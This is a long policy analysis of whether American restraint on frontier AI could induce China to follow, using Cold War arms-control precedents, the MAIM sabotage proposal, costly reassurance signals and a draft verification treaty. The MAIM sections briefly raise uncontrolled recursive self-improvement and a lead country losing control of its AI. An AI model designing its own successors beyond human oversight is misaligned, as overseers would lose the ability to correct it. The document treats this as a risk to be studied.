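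In Osgood's scheme, called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT), one side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule and invites the other side to do something comparable. If the rival responds, the next step is larger, as Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* explains. If the rival does nothing or takes advantage, the first side has lost little and still has the forces to defend itself. The steps should be easy to check and vary in kind.

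### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

In October 1949, American scientists proposed not building the hydrogen bomb, a much larger step than anything Osgood had in mind. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and some physicists and officials wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which would be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as existing bombs. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, for advice. The committee thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none of the eight members present wanted to make one (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

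They disagreed over the terms. Six of them wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally, in the hope of "providing by example some limitations on the totality of war". The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because no country could be sure its hydrogen bomb worked without testing it, and the United States could probably detect the test.

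The six argued that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate if the Soviets used a hydrogen bomb. Their case for restraint therefore did not depend on the Soviet Union also holding back.

Secretary of State Dean Acheson could not see why American restraint would lead to Soviet restraint. An essay in The New York Review of Books, written about three decades later by someone who regretted the outcome, concedes that Oppenheimer and his colleague James Conant never gave solid reasons for expecting it. Even some scientists who disliked the hydrogen bomb sided with Acheson. Arms Control Wonk (2011) quotes the chemist Harold Urey, who was "very unhappy" to conclude that the United States should build the bomb but did not want to lose the arms race on purpose. In a seven-minute meeting on 31 January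 1950, President Harry Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could make a hydrogen bomb. When they nodded, he said the United States had no choice.

The Soviet Union was already working on a hydrogen bomb. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, by the Russian weapons physicist German Goncharov, dates the first team of theorists to June 1946. In March 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets a detailed description of an American design, and that June the Soviet government ordered its weapons laboratory to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. By January 1949, nine months before the American advisers met, Andrei Sakharov had written the first report on the layered design that the Soviets tested in 1953.

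Truman's decision probably raised the priority of Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb. According to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*, a Soviet committee discussed the bomb within four days of Truman's order, and on 26 February 1950 the government called for a one-megaton weapon by 1954. The government might have done so anyway, since the success of its atomic bomb had just freed its weapons scientists from their most urgent task.

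Historians have argued ever since over what would have happened if Truman had accepted the advice. Lewis Strauss, the commissioner who first pressed for the bomb, thought the Soviet Union would have gained a lead and left the United States no time to catch up. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, tested this in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* by assuming that the Soviets completely ignored American restraint. He also made the argument in his book *The Advisors*.

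In reality, the United States exploded a full hydrogen bomb device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union did so in November 1955. In York's worst plausible case, the Soviets kept to that date, but the Americans started only after detecting the smaller Soviet test of August 1953. York estimated that the United States would then have had its own hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. A gap of a few months would not have mattered much, because turning a prototype into an arsenal takes years. The United States would also have had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, slightly more powerful than the device the Soviets tested in 1953.

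York thought it more likely that the Soviet bomb would have come several years later, because the 1952 test had shown Soviet scientists that a much better design existed. Goncharov's history partly supports this. Soviet scientists had started looking for a two-stage design before that test, but made little progress until reports of another huge American explosion in March 1954 convinced them that such a design worked. They found it that March and April. American progress helped the Soviets even without a stolen design, much as Chinese laboratories now benefit from seeing what American models can do.

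York put the chance of lasting Soviet restraint at "much less than an even chance" but thought it worth a small risk. The essay in The New York Review of Books accepts York's technical case but rejects the policy, because no president could have survived politically if the Soviets had made a breakthrough while the United States held back. In the essay's view, a better choice would have been to offer Moscow a mutual ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Fermi and Rabi had suggested something close to this, but nobody presented it to Truman. Nobody can know whether Stalin would have accepted, but the Soviet record before 1950 gives little reason to think he would have.

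### Nuclear tests, 1958–63

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. Both kept testing that summer. President Dwight Eisenhower then offered a one-year halt starting on 31 October, the day test-ban talks opened in Geneva. The Soviets tested twice more in early November, and then all three countries stopped. Soviet and Western scientists had already agreed on the outline of a monitoring system, according to the Hoover Institution.

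The halt lasted almost three years without a treaty. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had made no promise to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and exploded more than 50 bombs that autumn, including the largest ever. Such a series takes months to prepare, so the Soviets must have been preparing while their diplomats were still negotiating. Foreign instruments could detect the explosions but not the preparations. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but took nearly eight months to resume atmospheric ones. Historians disagree about how much the Soviet decision was influenced by that summer's crisis over Berlin, the French tests or generals who wanted to try out new warheads.

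Kennedy tried again on 10 June 1963, with a narrower, explicitly conditional promise. In a speech at American University in Washington, he said the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". The Columbus Dispatch called the speech an "appeasement cue", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers JFK's Strategy Peace Speech*. The US State Department's *328. Editorial Note* records that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told an American envoy the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt.

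Negotiators in Moscow initialed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July, 45 days after the speech. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Kennedy (1963), in *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, called it the first concrete result of 18 years of American efforts to limit the nuclear arms race. According to Russia Matters, over the next few months both governments announced cuts in military spending and in the production of bomb material, without negotiating the details.

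This is the best evidence for Osgood's scheme. Kennedy's step was small, public, conditional and easy to check, and larger steps followed. Kennedy also knew Osgood's book, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*. But it is hard to say how much the halt achieved. The two countries had come close to nuclear war over Cuba eight months earlier, and the Moscow talks were already arranged, since Kennedy announced them in the same speech. The halt also required little sacrifice, since each country had finished its latest series of atmospheric tests in late 1962 and could keep testing underground, which both did for nearly three more decades. In 1970 another essay in The New York Review of Books called the treaty the outstanding example of disarmament talks as a "theater of delusion".

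China refused to sign the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. It had not yet tested a nuclear weapon, and its government denounced the treaty as a fraud that would protect the countries that already had them. It carried out its first test in October 1964 and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980. Of the countries involved in 1963, China was in the position most like the one it holds in AI today, because it was behind the rivals that were proposing a limit.

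The Soviet Union later tried the same approach on the United States. *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (2019) recounts that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and said he would resume at the end of the year unless the United States stopped too. He extended the deadline several times, and in 1986 let American scientists place seismometers near the main Soviet test site. His halt met most of Osgood's conditions, but the United States kept testing because President Ronald Reagan's administration wanted to develop new warheads. The Soviet Union eventually resumed testing.

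### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its biological research to defense. He asked for nothing in return. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable in battle, that nuclear weapons already deterred attacks, and that biological weapons would mostly help poorer countries that could not afford nuclear ones. By 1973 the army had destroyed its stocks, and part of its main biological laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had become a cancer research center.

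The Soviet Union formally followed the American example. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, the day it opened for signature, and promised not to develop or keep such weapons. The convention has no inspectors. Within about two years the Soviet government had begun a large new program, much of it hidden inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

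The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, so Nixon's decision did not create its interest in them. Historians dispute whether American behavior made matters worse. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in a memoir that Soviet officials did not believe Nixon and assumed the Americans were hiding their own program. The American diplomat and historian Raymond Garthoff argued that US intelligence encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false information about secret weapons work. Soviet biologists had their own reason to continue, because they had persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering, then new, would make far better weapons.

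The United States lost very little by renouncing these weapons first, since it no longer wanted them. But its rival still wanted them and was not persuaded to follow, and without inspectors neither side could verify what the other was doing.

### Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991

The fastest matching response came as the Soviet Union was falling apart. On 27 September 1991 Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. Koch (2012), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, puts the ground-launched weapons at about 2,100 artillery shells and missile warheads. The next day American bombers stood down from alert for the first time in more than 30 years.

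Bush called on the Soviet Union to take similar steps, but nearly all the American measures were unconditional. The military's original plan covered only American action, and Defense Department civilians added the request for reciprocity. Gorbachev learned of the plan only hours before the speech.

Gorbachev replied eight days later. The Soviet Union would eliminate its nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles, remove short-range weapons from its navy, and take 503 long-range missiles off alert. The offer was broader than any American official had predicted, though parts of it changed little. Gorbachev took bombers off alert that were not routinely on alert, and promised to retire submarines that the Soviet Union already planned to scrap. In January 1992 Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, added further cuts. The two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000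 short-range weapons in all, according to NTI, and the US stockpile fell by nearly half between the end of 1990 and the end of 1994.

Both sides had reasons of their own. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, considered nuclear artillery "trouble-prone" and irrelevant, and many naval officers thought nuclear weapons got in the way of their ships' other work. Gorbachev had survived a coup attempt in August and was short of money, and thousands of warheads were in republics about to become independent. Ukraine and Belarus were more likely to hand over warheads if Moscow had promised to destroy them than if they would join Russia's arsenal.

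How much of its pledged cuts Russia carried out is still disputed. The pledges were not legally binding, and neither side could inspect the other's warheads. The countries exchanged progress reports at first, but Russia's became less informative and then stopped. Several Russian officials have since denied that the pledges still bind their government. The American officials Koch interviewed nevertheless call the initiatives a success, because the United States had been willing to make its cuts alone and regarded any Soviet cuts as a gain. American officials would be far less willing to give up their country's lead in AI whether or not China did the same.

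### Satellites and China's nuclear arsenal

American restraint has had less influence on China. In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. In April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris promised that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of this kind. The promise was unconditional, and anyone with a good radar could easily detect a violation.

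In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all countries to make the same promise. China and Russia voted against it. Chinese diplomats objected that the resolution covered only one kind of test and left countries free to develop, deploy and use anti-satellite weapons. China and Russia preferred their own draft treaty on weapons in space, which the United States considered impossible to verify. The United States also gave up little by making the pledge, because it had shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite.

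China has not destroyed a satellite in a test since 2007, when its test created more than 3,000 pieces of debris and greatly angered other countries. So China has done roughly what Harris asked for without agreeing to it, but it started 15 years before she asked.

China's nuclear arsenal grew quickly while a treaty limited the American one. From 2011 until it expired in February 2026, the New START treaty held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. The US Department of Defense estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by mid-2024, and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. In 2021, outside researchers used commercial satellite images to find around 300 new missile silos in China's deserts.

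The American limit depended on Russia's behavior, not China's, so this was not a test of restraint aimed at China. When the first Trump administration asked China to join talks on a new treaty, Beijing refused, saying its arsenal was far smaller. The limit was so far above China's total that it gave Beijing no reason to stop expanding its arsenal.

Analysts disagree over why China expanded its nuclear arsenal. Some think it feared losing its ability to retaliate as American missile defenses and precise conventional weapons improved. New START limited neither, so the treaty would have done little to ease that fear. Others think Chinese leaders want the standing of a great nuclear power, or want to discourage the United States from defending Taiwan. The silos are consistent with both explanations.

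China eventually followed an American halt to nuclear testing. The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. In July 1993 President Bill Clinton extended the halt and indicated that the United States might resume if another country tested. China tested that October, but Clinton left the halt in place. China held seven tests between October 1993 and July 1996 and used the time to finish developing smaller warheads for its new missiles. It then announced a halt and signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests. If China treated an American AI pause the same way, it would continue developing AI until it had the capabilities it wanted and then agree to a halt for all countries.

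### What the successful cases had in common

The table compares the cases, with the 1958 and 1963 test halts listed separately. The rival is the Soviet Union in the first five rows and China in the last two.

| Case | Was the step conditional? | Could others see compliance? | Did the rival want the weapon for its own sake? | Was the rival already committed? | Were the rival's politics changing? | Did the rival follow? |
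|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Two advisers wanted conditions, six did not | Tests yes, research no | Yes | Yes, on a small scale | No | Truman never tried it |
| All nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Yes | Most tests yes, preparations no | Yes | Yes | Somewhat | For almost three years |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it could test underground | Yes | Somewhat, after Cuba | Yes |
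| Biological weapons, 1969 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Only on paper |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Mostly no | Partly | Much less than before | Yes | Yes, very fast | Mostly |
| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | It made no pledge |
| Nuclear arsenal, 2011–26 | On Russia, not China | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Whether the rival still wanted the weapon seems to have mattered most. In 1985 Gorbachev halted nuclear testing visibly and conditionally, but Reagan's officials wanted to keep testing and did not join him. By 1991 Soviet leaders had come to see much of their short-range nuclear arsenal as a danger to themselves, and they matched American steps that were almost entirely unconditional. The Soviet Union was also changing politically by then, so one cannot tell from this case which change had more effect.

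Making restraint conditional on the rival's restraint helps when the rival would accept a mutual limit but would prefer to be the only one to continue. In the game with those preferences, China does better by stopping if the United States pledges to match what it does. Kennedy's 1963 promise suited that situation. A condition does not help with a rival that would continue either way, and it becomes less effective if the country that set it fails to act on it, as the United States did under Clinton in 1993.

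Being able to detect violations could not make a reluctant rival agree to a limit, but it helped limits last. The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, which other countries can detect, has lasted for more than 60 years between countries that often distrusted each other. The ban on biological weapons failed within about two years in a country where outsiders could not check for violations.

The successes differed from the failures in how much the rival would lose by giving up the activity. Kennedy left the Soviet Union free to keep testing underground, and Bush asked Gorbachev to scrap weapons he could barely afford to guard. The rival's existing commitment does not explain the difference, because the rival had a program in every case.

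Each time the United States held back first, it gave up something it valued little. Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons had little military use, Powell wanted to be rid of nuclear artillery, and the pledge on satellites left American missiles intact. The hydrogen bomb was the one case in which the United States might have stopped work on the most powerful weapon in prospect, and Truman refused. None of these cases shows a leading power giving up its most valued technology and a determined rival following. So few cases can't prove that this is impossible, but anyone who proposes it for AI has no precedent to cite.

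Osgood would probably not have recommended a complete halt to frontier AI either, because it is a single large step that is hard to check. A three-month halt, renewed only if Chinese laboratories stop too, would be much closer to his scheme.

### Where AI differs from weapons

A government that owns a weapon can give it up quickly. Bush's staff prepared the 1991 cuts in three weeks, with very few people involved, and the bombers stood down a day after the speech. But companies own most American and Chinese AI. To stop American development, a president would need legal authority over those companies and would face lawsuits, lobbying and falling share prices. Chinese leaders have more power over their companies, but they would still be giving up business they have spent years encouraging.

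The advisers of 1949 wrote that the hydrogen bomb had no known nonmilitary uses, so neither country would have given up any known civilian benefit by forgoing it. AI is useful in almost every industry, and most of China's reasons for developing it are civilian. Superintelligence is closer to the hydrogen bomb in this respect, because no business depends on it yet. But companies expect to reach it by improving products they already sell, so a government that wanted to prevent it would have to decide at what point to stop them.

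AI is also hard to count. In 1991, officials could list the artillery shells to be destroyed, and satellites can photograph missile silos. But a finished AI model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy, and the chips used to train a new model can also be used to answer customers' questions. The developers of the hydrogen bomb could be sure it worked only by setting off an explosion that foreign instruments would probably detect, but a laboratory can test a new AI model inside its own data center.

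A pause in AI development would also be easier to reverse than past restraint on nuclear weapons. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to destroy many of the weapons they withdrew, and in 1961 the Soviets needed months to prepare their new series of nuclear tests. An AI company that pauses a training run keeps the chips, the data and the partly trained model, so it could resume within days.

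## Could threats or reassurance change China's choice?

Restraint alone has rarely persuaded a determined rival to hold back, so some strategists want the United States to threaten China as well, and others want it to make promises. A threat of sabotage might deter China from a final push to superintelligence, but not from developing AI in general. A believable promise never to use AI to overthrow China's government could make Chinese leaders less afraid of American AI, but they would still want AI for economic growth.

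A threat works only if its target also expects to be safe if he complies. The economist Thomas Schelling, who shaped American thinking about nuclear deterrence, made this point, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies it to AI. A burglar who expects the police to shoot him either way has no reason to put his hands up. Likewise, if Chinese leaders expected the United States to build superintelligence and then use it to remove them, they would gain nothing by obeying an American demand to stop.

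### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for using threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They argued that no great power would let a rival become the only country with superintelligence. Each would sabotage the other's project first, and if both governments knew this, neither would start one.

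Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect governments to fear a decisive strategic advantage, which would let one country get its way in every field and keep that power indefinitely. They think the most likely route to it is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors with almost no human involvement. A small lead could then grow very quickly. The country in the lead might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies.

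The name MAIM is modeled on Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Under MAIM, however, governments threaten to make a rival's project fail before it is finished, rather than to retaliate afterward. A government would begin with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat could deter a country even if it never learned who had sabotaged its project.

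The threat applies to the United States as well as China. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which makes the same case, warns that other countries would not "stand idly by" if an American monopoly on power were imminent. The threat also applies only to a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to leave alone data centers that only serve consumers, so a Chinese company could keep running its chatbots and factory software.

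### Whether one country could dominate the rest

MAIM makes sense only if governments believe that a decisive advantage is possible. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it is, in a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. To dominate a nuclear power safely, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of that country's nuclear weapons at once, without having rehearsed the attack. The defender could move its launchers, build decoys or deliver bombs by means other than missiles. Fearon concludes that countries have less reason to take extreme measures to stop a rival from reaching AGI first.

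In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that there will be no single moment of danger, because superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. A country might have superhuman AI programmers years before it could turn new scientific ideas into weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most leading AI companies are planning for recursion, and that governments can't stake their security on those companies being wrong.

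Leaders might act on a mistaken fear, though. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks leaders' beliefs about AI will matter more than its actual capabilities. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to win permanently, they might consider a preventive attack, using force or cyberattacks to weaken it before an expected conflict. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unfounded worries about a disarming first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

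Mazarr reported early in 2026 that Chinese experts did not expect such a moment. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach advanced AI first, learn what it could through espionage, and then use the technology better than they do. If so, it would not want to sabotage the labs it was learning from.

### Where the threat could break down

A threat works only if the other side can recognize the line it must not cross. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that in nuclear deterrence the line is a nuclear attack, which nobody could miss. American laboratories already hand a growing share of their research to AI, but no comparable event in that process would clearly mark the start of recursive self-improvement. A country could also move toward the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

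Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AIs working without human researchers would be a clear enough line, and that deterrence often works without a precise one. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a blackout would be sudden and obvious to everyone. A vague line is riskier when the forbidden activity grows out of ordinary work, because each government can honestly believe it has not crossed the line.

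The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has called for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, also argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that recursion comes too late to be a good red line. A rival might have only weeks to notice the recursion, decide what to do and stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasts allow months or years.

Either way, the rival would have to see what was happening. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published on a site that Hendrycks edits, argues that spies may watch the wrong things. They can track chips and data centers fairly easily, but not a better algorithm. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington with R1, a model it had trained far more cheaply than comparable American models. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service,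 American analysts might mistake this for a dash to superintelligence and recommend sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to respond to a violation it can't detect. To get its inspectors in, it would have to threaten something else, such as other parts of its rival's economy, and states have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

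Sabotage also tends to delay programs without ending them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three precedents: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. North Korea still built nuclear weapons. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In MIRI's experience with war games about superintelligence, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects, and both continue more slowly. None of the three targets could retaliate against the United States as hard as China could.

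The threat of sabotage would also be weak if a country stood to lose only its project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country that gives up its project loses the same thing as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that tried would have to spend heavily on protecting its laboratories, which would slow its research, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate.

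Projects may also become harder to stop. Today's frontier laboratories need enormous data centers, which are difficult to hide or put underground. But a reader of Delaney's review, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, calculated that if training became three times as efficient every year, a training run that costs a billion dollars now would cost about $4 million in five years. Many organizations could then afford one in secret. MAIM is therefore more plausible before 2030 than in the mid-2030s.

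For MAIM to last, both countries would also have to stay vulnerable to each other's sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival would see it as a drastic escalation. Delaney says supporters of MAIM should not want American laboratories to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity. But the United States would want that security during a pause, to slow the spread of AI to China.

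The most serious objection is that the threat could start a war. Rehman and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if laboratories became resistant to covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. American commanders would have minutes to judge whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a nuclear warhead, and Delaney notes that they might be unable to tell.

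Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They have a point, since a frightened government might attack with or without a doctrine. They hope that agreed escalation steps and better information would make a hasty attack less likely. But a government that announces a red line also stakes its reputation on enforcing it. If a rival seemed to cross that line, leaders would feel pressure to act even if they doubted the evidence.

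### Which country the threat would restrain

Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. That makes the chance of all three about 25%. These figures are one analyst's guesses, but they show that the outcome depends on several uncertain steps.

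They also describe China restraining the United States. As long as American laboratories lead, they are more likely to attempt the dash, so the threat applies to Washington first. It would apply to Beijing if the United States paused and China took the lead. Instead of restarting their own race, American officials could then warn that they would sabotage a Chinese attempt at recursion. By Schelling's rule, though, they would also have to convince China that they would not exploit its compliance to retake the lead.

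Even in that case, China could go on building everything short of superintelligence. MIRI would prefer an earlier limit that outsiders could observe more easily, such as a cap on advanced chip factories or on the computing power in a country's data centers. That would leave more time to respond, but Chinese leaders would probably resist this broader limit far harder than a ban on recursion, and the United States would have to threaten something worse to enforce it.

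### Promising not to use AI against other countries

Patell and Guest start from the same fear of American dominance, but they want the United States to calm it. They use "restraint" to mean that the United States would never use powerful AI to threaten another state's survival, even if it easily could. American companies could keep building such AI. The policy is meant to make a preventive attack less likely. A less frightened China might also hurry less, although the policy does not aim to persuade it to stop developing AI.

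Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss such promises because "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." Patell and Guest agree that words alone would not be credible, and ask what the United States could do to make a promise believable. They borrow four kinds of costly signal from the study of international relations and add a fifth kind of step, a "foreclosure guarantee," which would remove the option of attacking.

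| Kind of step | When the United States pays | A concrete measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A law requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against another state |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI models reliably respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Installment cost | In later years, whatever it does | Continuing to fund that research |
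| Reducible cost | Now, with the money back if it keeps the promise | AI chips in a country that could seize them |
| Foreclosure guarantee | It gives up the ability to break the promise | Missiles that disable themselves in Chinese airspace |

A simplified version of their mathematics shows why these steps differ. Suppose that an aggressive American government would gain *V* by dominating China and lose *m* by breaking its promise. It keeps the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. If it gives up *m* in advance, whatever it does later, it ends up with *V* − *m* by breaking the promise and −*m* by keeping it, so it still breaks the promise. Sunk and installment costs therefore don't change what an aggressive government would do.

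China can't learn much about American intentions from American reassurances. A peaceful US government would make concessions to avoid a Chinese attack, but an aggressive one would concede at least as much, because it needs time to finish its AI. Research on controlling AI models is an especially weak signal, since American companies want models that follow instructions anyway.

Tying hands can change the government's decision, but *m* would have to be enormous. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A country that breaks a promise normally loses some trust, and other countries can punish it later. A country that dominated the world would have less to fear from them, and American voters might not mind breaking a promise to an adversary. The record on war powers isn't reassuring. Presidents used force in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018 without asking Congress first, and the Trump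 administration said it did not need approval to bomb Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

The other obstacle is that intentions change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Chinese leaders might trust the current president and still worry about the next one, or about what the same president would want once victory looked easy. A law helps more than a speech because a new president can't repeal it alone. Regular talks between the two governments would also help a little by giving Chinese officials fresh evidence of American intentions.

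Keeping American chips in another country would put something more tangible than the United States' reputation at risk. American companies could still use the chips over the internet, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked China. An aggressive United States might accept losing a hundred billion dollars' worth of chips to gain control of the world. It might also try to retake them by force, although it would then have to strike the host and China at the same time.

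Steps that remove the option would solve both problems if they worked. A missile that shut down on entering Chinese airspace would protect China whoever was president. But China would have to be sure that nobody could remove the lock, that the United States had no secret missiles without one, and that the locked weapons made up most of the American arsenal. Patell and Guest similarly suggest AI models that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty. No developer can yet guarantee that a model will always refuse, and a model could contribute to a new weapon through ordinary scientific research without anyone asking it for one.

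Washington is far from accepting several of these measures today. Some could backfire, because a new American rule about superweapons might convince Chinese officials that the United States was about to acquire them.

### How much reassurance would be enough

China might attack without being certain that the United States would dominate it. Patell and Guest point out that Chinese leaders could doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one against them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they put each of these at 70%, which makes the chance of domination 34%. If a preventive war would do them a quarter of the harm that domination would, and would be certain to prevent it, they would attack whenever the chance of domination was above 25%. American promises that lowered only their estimate that the United States would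 use its advantage against them, from 70% to 50%, would bring the chance of domination down to 24.5%, just below that threshold.

Gan's game, in which racing together doubles the risk of catastrophe, illustrates how a promise could affect China's AI program. If the United States advances and China pauses, China's payoff is 0.6, because the United States takes all the control. If a promise guaranteed China an equal share of control, its payoff from pausing would be 0.8 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.2, compared with 1.0 for racing. China would do better to pause if it thought the promise had more than a one-in-four chance of being kept.

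But these payoffs leave out economic growth. If growth just offset the cost of developing AI, racing would be worth 1.8 to China, and China would pause only if it were more than 75% sure the United States would keep its promise. If growth were worth another 0.5, China would keep developing AI even if it trusted the United States completely. A promise about how America will use its AI can remove China's fear, but China would still lose the growth by pausing.

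Mazarr proposes a different promise, in which each country formally commits not to attack the other's AI projects. He would combine it with stronger defenses and continued American investment in AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare to counter an adversary's new weapons. These policies could make a war less likely, but they would not slow AI development in either country, and Frelinger and Mueller do not intend them to.

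An unconditional promise not to attack would also rule out MAIM. The United States could instead promise not to attack Chinese projects as long as China did not begin a recursion, and accept the same rule for its own projects. MIRI suggests studying such arrangements, with assurances that both countries would share the benefits of AI. China would then have those benefits as a reason to comply, in addition to the threat of attack, but each government would still need to know whether the other had begun a recursion.

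## How could each country check that the other had stopped?

Each government could probably find any very large data center that the other tried to hide, and inspectors could confirm that a known one had no power. But they could not yet be sure that a data center still in use was only serving customers, not training a stronger model. Military AI would be even harder to check, because it can run on a few ordinary-looking machines in places that armed forces keep closed to foreigners.

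How easily each country could verify that the other was keeping a commitment depends on what the commitment limits. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and uses as much electricity as a town, so outsiders have a good chance of noticing it. The chips are expensive and come from a handful of factories, which keep sales records. Research into better methods leaves less evidence, such as papers, job changes and small experiments. Limits on using finished models are the hardest to check, because outsiders can see what a company sells but not what it runs for itself. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few.

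### The draft agreement of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that shows what a verified halt might involve. The four authors, including Barnett, work at MIRI and want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops AI from advancing toward superintelligence, for decades if necessary. They accept that neither government wants this yet and describe their numbers as guesses.

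The rules on training depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run takes in total.

| Operations in the training run | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned | DeepSeek-V3, at 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring | A model with up to a third of DeepSeek-V3's training |
| Less than 10²² | Allowed without oversight | Anything 16 H100 chips can train in a week |
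| More than 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Banned | A major upgrade of a model that predates the treaty |

The ban would cover nearly every recent frontier model. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about four times the limit, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with roughly 65 times. Companies could keep running these models but could not improve them much. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better methods would get more out of the same number of operations. Officials could make exceptions for uses such as medical AI or self-driving cars.

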